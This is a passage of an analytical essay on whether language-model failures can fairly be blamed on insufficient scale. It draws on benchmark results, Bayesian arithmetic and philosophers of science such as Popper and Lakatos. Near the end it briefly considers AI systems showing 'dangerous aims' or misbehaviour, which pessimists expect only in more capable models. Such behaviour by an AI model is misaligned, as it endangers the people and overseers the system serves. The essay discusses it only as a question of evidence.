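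That conclusion has not held up. OpenAI describes former mathematicians on its staff watching a model resolve one question after another that they had long thought about. But irrelevant details still reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy in Gema and colleagues' 2025 study of longer reasoning, and success in mathematics doesn't show that later models have overcome this problem.

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks. The models solved small versions but failed completely at around ten disks. A model that made each move correctly 99.9% of the time would complete all 1,023 moves on only 36% of attempts, and at 99% it would almost never finish. The models could therefore have learned the method and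 still failed completely on the long version because they made occasional mistakes.

Critics of the study pointed out that models could write a short program that solved the puzzle at any size. Apple's researchers had a good reply to the claim that the models merely hadn't found the method, since giving them the method in the prompt didn't help. The models couldn't follow it for a thousand steps without a tool. Current models routinely write and run programs as they work, which avoids the problem but doesn't show that they could now follow the method that far unaided.

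### Whether size was the cure

Later models usually differ from earlier ones in several ways. Even so, people who blamed size for an earlier model's wrong answer often treat a later model's right answer to the same question as confirmation.

Alexander's first retest is the stronger evidence that size helped, since GPT-3 had a similar design to GPT-2 and 117 times as many parameters. Alexander called the newer model in his second retest a "bigger version of GPT-3", but Marcus identifies it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions. The largest InstructGPT model that OpenAI described in its research had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. If Alexander used that model, any improvement he found on the six prompts did not come from added parameters.

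The image bet has the same problem. Alexander had expected a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" to solve everything, but DALL-E 3 passed two of the five prompts. GPT-4o passed all five. DALL-E 2 and 3 gradually refined random noise into a picture, whereas GPT-4o produced images within the same model that handled language. Alexander was right that the failures would go away, and by when, but the model that passed had a different design, which he hadn't thought necessary. Vitor had also teased him for predicting in 2020 that models would have 100 trillion parameters by about 2022. Many of the failures went away even though models didn't reach that size by then.

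Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect this second stage, so researchers can look for models that gained ability while their loss stayed the same.

*Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports figures from Kaplan for several OpenAI models. The capability score comes from an index used at Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer.

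| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a larger model, scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. But o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, gained 15.5 and 22 points with almost no change in loss. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, rose from 130 to 140 in the same way. Larger pretraining helped in this comparison, but less than the later training did.

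GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by Transformer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and it attributes the speedup to reasoning models.

Pretraining has improved too, and faster than more compute would easily explain. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. Under a scaling law, the yearly fall should shrink over time if compute grows at a steady rate.

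With the exponent of 0.048 that Gwern used for GPT-3, reducing a loss of 0.90 by 0.022 would take about 1.7 times as much compute, and reducing it by 0.156 would take about 50 times as much. These multiples are only illustrative, since the exponent came from different text and the loss floor for OpenAI's code is unknown. But a fiftyfold increase in compute every year would be extraordinary, so better methods probably caused much of the 0.156 reduction.

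gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation, in which size plays a larger part. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research all at once and use computing power that it hadn't been able to use before. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but treats it as the default explanation. Part of the jump could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, though he doubts that the graph's shape is an artefact.

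Kaplan, who has access to Anthropic's training records, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish makes the same point in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, and says outsiders have generally overestimated how much compute Claude needs. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, even when the final model isn't especially large.

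The effects of size and algorithms can't be separated completely, because some algorithms work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that splits a model into specialised parts. The design makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 operations 4 times as efficient. If a company adopted it while scaling up from the smaller run to the larger one, part of the gain would come from the two changes together and couldn't be assigned to either one.

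### Smaller models that now succeed

The most direct way to check whether a model failed because it was too small is to test a later model that is no larger. If the later model succeeds, the earlier one had enough parameters and lacked something else.

GSM8K is a good task for this because GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored only 46.9% on it even with written steps. Google's technical report on Gemma 3, a family of open models released in 2025, gives scores of 62.8% for the 1-billion-parameter version and 89.2% for the 4-billion-parameter version. The larger of these two has about 1/44 as many parameters as GPT-3 and scored nearly twice as high.

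The Gemma model didn't need more training compute than GPT-3 either. Google trained it on about 4 trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for GPT-3. Since compute grows with parameters times data, the Gemma model used roughly a third as much. It did have 13 times as much text, better text, and further training that rewarded correct answers to maths problems. A shortage of scale didn't cause GPT-3's failure if "scale" means parameters or compute, but it may have been part of the cause if "scale" means data.

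OpenAI had found something similar much earlier, when people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3. They were judging how well the models followed requests, which depends partly on elicitation, so the result doesn't show that the smaller model knew more.

Commercial models follow the same pattern, although their developers rarely publish sizes. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted in December 2024 that the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten Anthropic's previous top model, Claude 3 Opus, on several benchmarks. Sonnet cost $15 per million output tokens, while Opus cost $75. Price is an imperfect guide to size, but a fivefold difference suggests that Sonnet was considerably smaller.

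In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, competitors start from a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and try to reach a fixed loss as quickly as possible on the same eight chips. According to 4o4 AI's summary of an analysis by the evaluation group METR, training became about 31 times faster over 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Some of this came from using the chips more efficiently, but competitors also found ways for the model to learn more from each token.

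Beren, who writes about training models from practical experience, thinks better data is the main reason that tiny models now outperform the huge ones of a few years ago. A model trained mostly on mathematics and code instead of ordinary web text learns those skills with far fewer parameters. Beren adds, more cynically, that developers also choose data that resembles the tests. Newer models aren't always deeper. The largest Llama 3 model had 126 layers, while DeepSeek-V4 has 61.

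The concern about tests applies to Gemma's score. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and in the irrelevant-clause experiment a small model did well on the original questions but much worse when they were changed slightly. Gemma's score is therefore better evidence that a small model can learn to solve this kind of problem than evidence that it reasons as robustly as a large one.

Large models also contribute a good deal to the training of small ones. Google trained Gemma 3 partly to imitate the predictions of a larger model. SemiAnalysis, cited by Understanding AI, reported that Anthropic had trained a large Claude 3.5 Opus and used it to produce training data for Sonnet instead of releasing it. In cases like these, the small model has enough parameters for the skill, but its developers may have needed a larger model to train it.

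More parameters could still have helped in 2020. Google's PaLM did far better on GSM8K with 540 billion parameters than with 8 billion, and the two versions had the same design and much the same training. Increasing size was one way to fix the failure, and better training turned out to be another. People who expected a larger model to succeed were right, but they would have been wrong to infer that only a larger model could. The sceptics' explanation fares no better on this task, since Gemma 3 is still a transformer trained first to predict the next token.

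## When unequal treatment makes a view untestable

Gemma's scores helped settle an argument about GPT-3, but only five years later. People arguing about a new failure have to decide now how much a small model's result should change their minds. They are often right to give successes and failures different weights, but they risk giving one kind of result no weight at all.

### How much one result should count

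Let H be the claim that a training method will produce a certain ability in a large model, and suppose a researcher starts out giving H a 50% chance of being true. She then tests a small model for the ability. Even if H is true, most models this small would lack the ability, so she gives the model a 10% chance of passing. If H is false, the model still has a 1% chance of passing, through luck or a flaw in the test.

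A success is ten times as probable if H is true as if it is false, so it raises her odds on H from 1:1 to 10:1, and her probability from 0.50 to 0.91. A failure is almost as probable if H is true (0.90) as if it is false (0.99), so it lowers her probability only from 0.50 to 0.48.

The researcher is right to treat the two results so differently. But each failure is still some evidence, and the evidence accumulates. Ten independent failures would bring her probability for H to 0.28. Real failures, however, are rarely independent. Ten models trained on the same poor text may all fail for the same reason, in which case the tenth failure adds very little evidence to the first.

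Different assumptions reverse the pattern. Suppose a method that works at scale should succeed in a small model 90% of the time, while a method that fails at scale should still succeed in a small model half the time. A success then raises the probability of H only to 0.64, and a failure lowers it to 0.17. This is how a sceptic reads the evidence. Both sides can follow the rules of probability and still disagree about how often a small model should succeed if the method works at scale. To settle that, they need to know something about the mechanism.

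### What happens when failures don't count

Now suppose that the researcher counts successes as before but ignores failures, on the grounds that the model was small. Before the test, she expects a success with probability 0.055 (the average of 0.10 and 0.01) and a failure with probability 0.945. If she counts both, the average of the beliefs she might end up with is

0.055 × 0.91 + 0.945 × 0.48 = 0.50

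which is where she started. If she ignores failures, the average is

0.055 × 0.91 + 0.945 × 0.50 = 0.52

So before running the test, she expects it to make her more confident in H. That can't be right, because if she already knew that the evidence would favour H on average, she should have raised her probability without the test. She has broken *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, more commonly called the law of total expectation. The rule requires her average probability after the test to equal her probability before it, but allows a fall to be more likely than a rise. Nearly 95% of the time, she should end up slightly less confident, which balances the small chance of a large rise.

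The error of two percentage points grows with every test. Suppose H is false and she tests 100 small models. There is a 63% chance that at least one will pass by luck. If exactly one does and she ignores the other 99, she will be 91% sure that H is true. If she counts them all, her probability for H will be below 0.1%, because about ten of the models should have passed if H were true. If researchers don't publish their failures, readers can make the same mistake without ignoring anything.

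A sceptic who counts failures and ignores successes makes the opposite error, and expects to drop from 0.50 to 0.48 on average.

A stricter rule applies to tests that a model can only pass or fail. If a pass is equally probable whether or not H is true, then a failure is too. Failing a test therefore cannot be strong evidence about H if passing the same test is no evidence. The essay about surprising reasoning failures seems to break this rule. Its defence is that publishing the tasks changed the test, because developers could then train models on them. But if passing the published tasks is no longer evidence about H, failing them isn't either.

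### Failing at the promised scale

Suppose the small model failed, lowering the researcher's probability for H to 0.48, and a company then builds a model at the scale where H predicts success. She puts the chance that this model fails at 20% if H is true, since something else could go wrong, and at 99% if H is false. If it fails, her probability for H falls from 0.48 to about 0.16. This one failure is as much evidence against H as about 17 independent failures in small models.

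That test was possible only because H specified a scale. A proponent may answer that the method needs another tenfold increase in compute. This reply is reasonable if the proponent's overall confidence falls. For example, someone might begin with a 50% chance that the method will never work, and a 10% chance that it will start to work at each of the next five tenfold increases in compute. In this example, the tests never give a wrong result, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

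| Increases tried without success | Chance that the next one works | Chance that the method ever works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 11% | 44% |
| 2 | 13% | 38% |
| 3 | 14% | 29% |
| 4 | 17% | 17% |
| 5 | – | 0% |

After each failure, this person should be a little more hopeful about the next increase and less hopeful about the method. It's like waiting for a bus that should come within the hour. If it hasn't come after 50 minutes, it is more likely than before to arrive in the next ten, but it is also more likely not to be running.

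Someone who won't name a limit can avoid most of this decline. If they spread the same 50% evenly over 50 tenfold increases, five failures lower it only to 47%. But they have then given the ability only a 5% chance of appearing within the first five increases, a figure many sceptics would accept. Most of their 50% is for models that nobody will ever be able to build.

### Theories that fit every result

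The philosopher Karl Popper became interested in this problem as a young man in Vienna. In 1919 he told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained the case easily, without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler could presumably now add this case to the thousand.

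Popper (1963), in *Science as Falsification*, was troubled that Adler's psychology could explain any behavior. He imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place, which astronomers could check during an eclipse. Finding no shift would have been strong evidence against the theory.

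Popper concluded that a good theory forbids some results, and that a confirmation should count only if the prediction could have failed. Although he didn't put it this way, his complaint about Adler fits the arithmetic above. If a theory explains the murder and the rescue equally easily, the theory being true makes neither more probable, so neither is evidence for it.

Arguments about scaling can become untestable when either side counts every result in its favour. If a larger model succeeds, a proponent can say that scaling works, and if it fails, that it was still too small. A sceptic can say that a model that fails doesn't understand, and that one that succeeds has only matched patterns.

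Popper argued that people can claim the support of evidence for a view only if they have agreed beforehand which observations would count against it. He thought an untestable idea could still be true or valuable. He believed that Freud and Adler had probably seen some things correctly, and that some scientific theories had begun as myths.

### Which assumption to blame

However, a single failed prediction rarely refutes anything. The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists always test a group of assumptions together, so a failure shows that at least one of them is wrong but not which. A proponent of scaling who predicts that a model will pass a test has to assume that the training method is sound, that the model has enough parameters, that its learning rate was suitable, that it was trained on the right text and that the prompt was clear. Saying that the model failed because it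 was small keeps the assumption about the training method and gives up the one about parameters. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further and argued that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their others.

The history of astronomy includes a good and a bad example of this move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes how Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit was also slightly wrong, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. But Vulcan did not exist, and nobody could explain Mercury's orbit satisfactorily until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

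Nobody could have told from the form of the argument which planet was real, but in both cases the astronomers had said roughly where to look. If they had said only that something somewhere must be disturbing Mercury, they would never have had to admit they were wrong.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos used cases like these to revise Popper's account. He thought scientists were often right to keep a theory that had failed a test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he described a research programme as having a "hard core" of claims that its supporters won't give up, and secondary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if its adjustments lead to new predictions and some of them come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away what already happened, or if the new predictions keep failing. Lakatos thought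 Newton's programme was progressive because it let Edmond Halley predict when and where a comet would return. He thought Marxism was degenerating because its supporters' explanations for events such as a revolution in unindustrialised Russia were "cooked up after the event".

One of his examples closely matches the claim that a model is too small. If the Earth moves around the sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly against the more distant ones over the course of a year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but astronomers didn't detect the shift until 1838. For nearly three centuries, Copernicus's supporters had to say that the stars were too far away for existing instruments to detect it. They were right, and the argument was fair. It implied how large the shift could be, so each time a better telescope showed no shift, they had to place the stars farther away. The theory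 also had other successes, and most astronomers had accepted it long before 1838.

Lakatos also required that the new predictions be surprising. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a new theory only if it leads to facts that its predecessor or rival did not. By this standard, a result can decide between Marcus and proponents of scaling only if they disagreed about it beforehand, which excludes a lot of what people say about scaling. Marcus and most proponents both expect the next model to score higher and still make silly mistakes, so neither outcome would help either side.

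### Whether the scaling hypotheses can fail

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin apply Popper's test to the weak and strong scaling hypotheses. The weak hypothesis passes because it would be false if loss stopped falling as compute grew. But they find it uninteresting by itself, since people care about loss only because they think it is connected to what models can do.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin think the strong hypothesis fails the test because its supporters don't say which abilities will appear, or when. Following Schaeffer and colleagues, they define an emergent ability as one that appears both suddenly and unpredictably. If the abilities are unpredictable by definition, the only prediction left is that larger models may be able to do something new. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call this "an empty check that yields no empirical cash". Some cognitive scientists also describe human abilities as emergent,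 but they try to explain abilities that people are already known to have, so their theories can be shown to be wrong.

It is also hard to know what a test measures in a language model. IQ scores are informative about people because those who do well on IQ tests also tend to do well on other kinds of reasoning. Journalists have reported IQ scores for GPT-4 and Claude 3, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider them meaningless because the models' scores don't show those correlations. If we don't know what a test measures in a model, a higher score doesn't establish that a new ability has appeared. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions in advance and use several kinds of scoring, including some that give partial credit.

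Their criticism of the strong hypothesis is fair to many of its supporters, but the hypothesis doesn't have to be so vague. An insurance company can predict how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a proponent could publish 100 tasks on which current models score no better than chance, and predict that a model of the same design with ten times the compute will beat chance on at least 20 of them. If it beat chance on only two, the prediction would be wrong, even though it didn't specify which abilities would emerge.

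A view can also lose support without being strictly falsifiable. The claim that new abilities will appear at some scale is compatible with any number of failures, because there is always a larger scale to try. But if several tenfold increases in scale in a row brought no new abilities, the claim would become much less probable, as in the table above.

Some evidence can also come from inside the models. The usual argument for the strong hypothesis is that a model has to learn how the world works to predict text well. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an experiment in which a model trained on the game of Othello formed an internal picture of the board and used it to choose moves. This supports the argument in one simple case. Evidence that such pictures did not become more accurate as loss fell would count against the argument.

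The weak hypothesis is harder to refute than has been suggested. Many fitted curves include a floor, so researchers expect the loss to level off eventually. If it levels off sooner than expected, they can refit the curve with a higher floor or decide that they made a mistake in training. To test the hypothesis properly, they have to publish the curve before training the larger model and say how far the result can fall from it before it counts against the hypothesis.

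### Bets and named tasks

The bet on image generators made a vague disagreement testable by specifying five prompts and a date. Others have tried to do the same with broader claims. In a commentary for *Fortune*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet that his view of AI's future was mistaken. In December 2024, Marcus agreed to a smaller bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI.

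*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-level discovery. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks can't all be done by separate systems, and the judges will allow roughly a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work for each. Marcus stakes $2,000 and Brundage $20,000, so Brundage would need to be about 91% confident for the bet to be worth taking, although both have promised to give their stakes to charity whatever happens.

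The bet will test what Brundage and Marcus expect of AI by a certain date, but not the strong scaling hypothesis, because the winning systems could have a completely new design. Brundage could win even if Marcus was right that researchers needed new ideas. To test the hypothesis, they would have had to agree on which design changes were allowed.

Predictions about named tasks also leave room for argument. In January 2026, a forecaster at the blog Planned Obsolescence gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that by mid-August, models had finished two Pokémon games and achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, both of which were on the easier list. They clearly couldn't organise a wedding for 100 guests. A child's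 birthday party was harder to judge, because AI seemed able to do each part, but there was no public example of it doing the whole thing.

The forecaster had also given AI a 20% chance of writing a paper from scratch that a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. By August, models had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some readers doubted that they could write up the results well enough on their own. The forecaster called the prediction ambiguous, though beaten "in spirit". Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that the mathematician Daniel Litt, by contrast, had conceded a bet on a similar question, whether AI could write a paper worthy of a leading journal. The bet followed a discussion in which he had made fun of inflated predictions about AI in March 2025.

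Litt changed his mind toward the view he had bet against. The Planned Obsolescence forecaster did something similar in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March. By then, one of the January forecasts, about how long a software task AI could complete, already looked too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least some of the time on 14 of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours.

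But in August, the same forecaster was reluctant to raise the chances of more extreme developments, even though AI was reaching the named tasks 30% to 50% faster than expected. One reason the forecaster gave was that easily specified tasks are also easier for AI. This effect is real and makes success on those tasks weaker evidence about messier work. However, the forecaster knew what kind of tasks they were when making the forecasts. If the estimates already allowed for this, the early successes should still count. Slow progress even on tasks that suited AI would have been a particularly strong reason to expect slower progress elsewhere.

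Optimists have missed many dated forecasts too. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judged mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, but none did.

A forecast that comes true a year late is clearly better than one that is wrong by a century. But "right, only a year late" can become an excuse, just as "right, but the model was too small" can. Someone who gave 60% to an event that didn't happen should lose a little confidence after that one miss, but someone who misses every deadline and sets a new one each time should lose a lot.

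### When a scaling trend seems to break

In June 2025 an interviewer asked Jared Kaplan, who helped discover the scaling laws, what evidence would convince him that the curve was changing. Kaplan said his first inclination would be to think "we've screwed up AI training in some way" (Kaplan, 2025, *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*). The network might be badly designed, or there might be a hidden bottleneck or a problem with numerical precision. He said it would take a lot to convince him that scaling had stopped working, because so many apparent breaks in the previous five years had turned out to be mistakes in training.

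This is a sound way to find faults. Kaplan says he mostly uses scaling laws to check whether training is broken. Engineers can look for each fault he suspects, and if they find and fix it, the loss should return to the curve they had already drawn. That is a new prediction that can fail, like the predicted position of Neptune. He also has good reason to suspect a mistake first, if mistakes have usually been the cause.

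The danger arises when nobody finds a mistake. Suppose that 95% of apparent breaks in a trend come from mistakes, and that a careful search finds the mistake, when there is one, 80% of the time. If the first search finds nothing, the chance that the trend has really broken rises from 5% to 21%. It rises to 57% after a second independent search finds nothing, and to 87% after a third. So even someone who starts out 95% confident that a break comes from a mistake should change their mind after two or three failed searches.

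When Kaplan was asked what evidence would defeat the theory for him, he called the question hard and didn't say how many failed searches it would take or name any other sign. His answer doesn't show that he would protect the theory from all evidence.

If engineers restore a broken scaling trend by correcting a bug, both scaling hypotheses can still be true. If they can restore it only with a fundamentally new design, loss may continue to fall, but the strong hypothesis is in doubt because it assumed no such design would be needed. A proponent who counts every successful design change as a repair has, without acknowledging it, replaced the claim that this method will scale with the claim that researchers will think of something.

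In the same talk, Kaplan advised company founders to build products that don't quite work yet. If a product fails because Claude 4 is "a little bit too dumb", he said, Claude 5 may make it work. Kaplan attributes the failure to the current model's limits, but he also specifies which model should succeed, so a founder whose product still fails with Claude 5 has some evidence against that explanation.

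### One standard for everyone

Critics complain that "it needs more scale" can't be tested, but the complaint applies equally to "it doesn't really understand". If no performance on any test would show understanding, failing a test can't show a lack of it either. Marcus's list of tasks for 2027 is much better in this respect, because he has said in advance what would impress him.

Both sides leave this out in a recent exchange. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of doubting, at every stage since GPT-2, that AI would become more intelligent. If this is accurate, each new GPT contradicted Pinker's prediction, and he should have lost some confidence each time. But Alexander quotes Pinker making a different argument, that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that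 it can learn some facts only by observation and experiment. No new model could refute this as it stands, since every system is bad at something. Alexander replies that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will exceed human intelligence. He doesn't say which GPT that will be or how anyone would tell.

The claim that dangerous behaviour will appear only in more capable systems raises the same issue. If a sign of dangerous aims in a weak system is as informative as a success in the researcher's first test, a pessimist can take one incident very seriously and be only slightly reassured by a year without one. But a pessimist who says that good behaviour in weak systems is no evidence can't use their bad behaviour as evidence. An optimist who says that misbehaviour is only confusion and will fade needs to name the level of ability by which it should have faded.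 Some optimists do treat the failures as evidence. Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, whom Shapira quotes in *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, used to think alignment would come with scale and no longer does.

The pessimists' view is especially hard to test because, if they are right, the decisive test could kill everyone. No one can reasonably insist on waiting for that test, so earlier signs matter more. If a pessimist can't name any, the danger may still be real and worth preparing for, but results from current models can't count as evidence for or against it.

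### Conditions for blaming size

Someone can fairly blame the freezer mistake on the model's size, but they have to say more than that the model was too small.

First, they need a mechanism for the failure. They might say that very few sentences depend on knowing what a freezer does to ice cream, so training has used the model's limited parameters for more common patterns. This also clarifies which kind of scale they mean. A model with more parameters and more training text should do better, while one with more parameters and the same text might not.

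They should then name the scale at which they expect the result to change and a test that would show it. For example, they could predict that a model of the same design with ten times the parameters and data will answer correctly on at least 45 of 50 new sentences about heating and cooling. If they are unsure of the scale, they can spread their probability over several sizes, as in the earlier table, as long as they become less confident each time a model of one of those sizes fails.

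The larger model may not exist for years, so proponents should also say what evidence they expect to find in existing models. Here, the probability of "freeze" relative to "melt" should rise as the smaller models in the family increase in size, even while "melt" remains the more likely answer. Not every ability shows such partial success before it appears, and proponents who expect none here should say so before looking. They would then need some other sign, such as larger models learning the task from fewer examples. If they can't name one, they may still be right, but they have no evidence that the failure is due to size until someone builds the larger model.

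A sceptic who blames the design has to meet the same conditions. They should say what the design prevents the model from learning, how large a model could become and still make the mistake, and what the smaller models should show in the meantime. Their view would gain some support if the probability of "freeze" didn't rise at all across a hundredfold increase in size. If the probability rose steadily, they should become less confident even before the larger model gets the answer right.

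Finally, the proponent has to apply the same explanation to the model's successes. Suppose the small model wrongly wrote "melt" because that word often appears near "ice cream". It would also write "melt" in a sentence about ice cream left in the sun, and would be correct for the same bad reason. Anyone who excuses the first answer as a small model's shortcut can't treat the second as early knowledge of physics and extrapolate from it to larger models, unless the model also gets new sentences right where the shortcut would give the wrong word.
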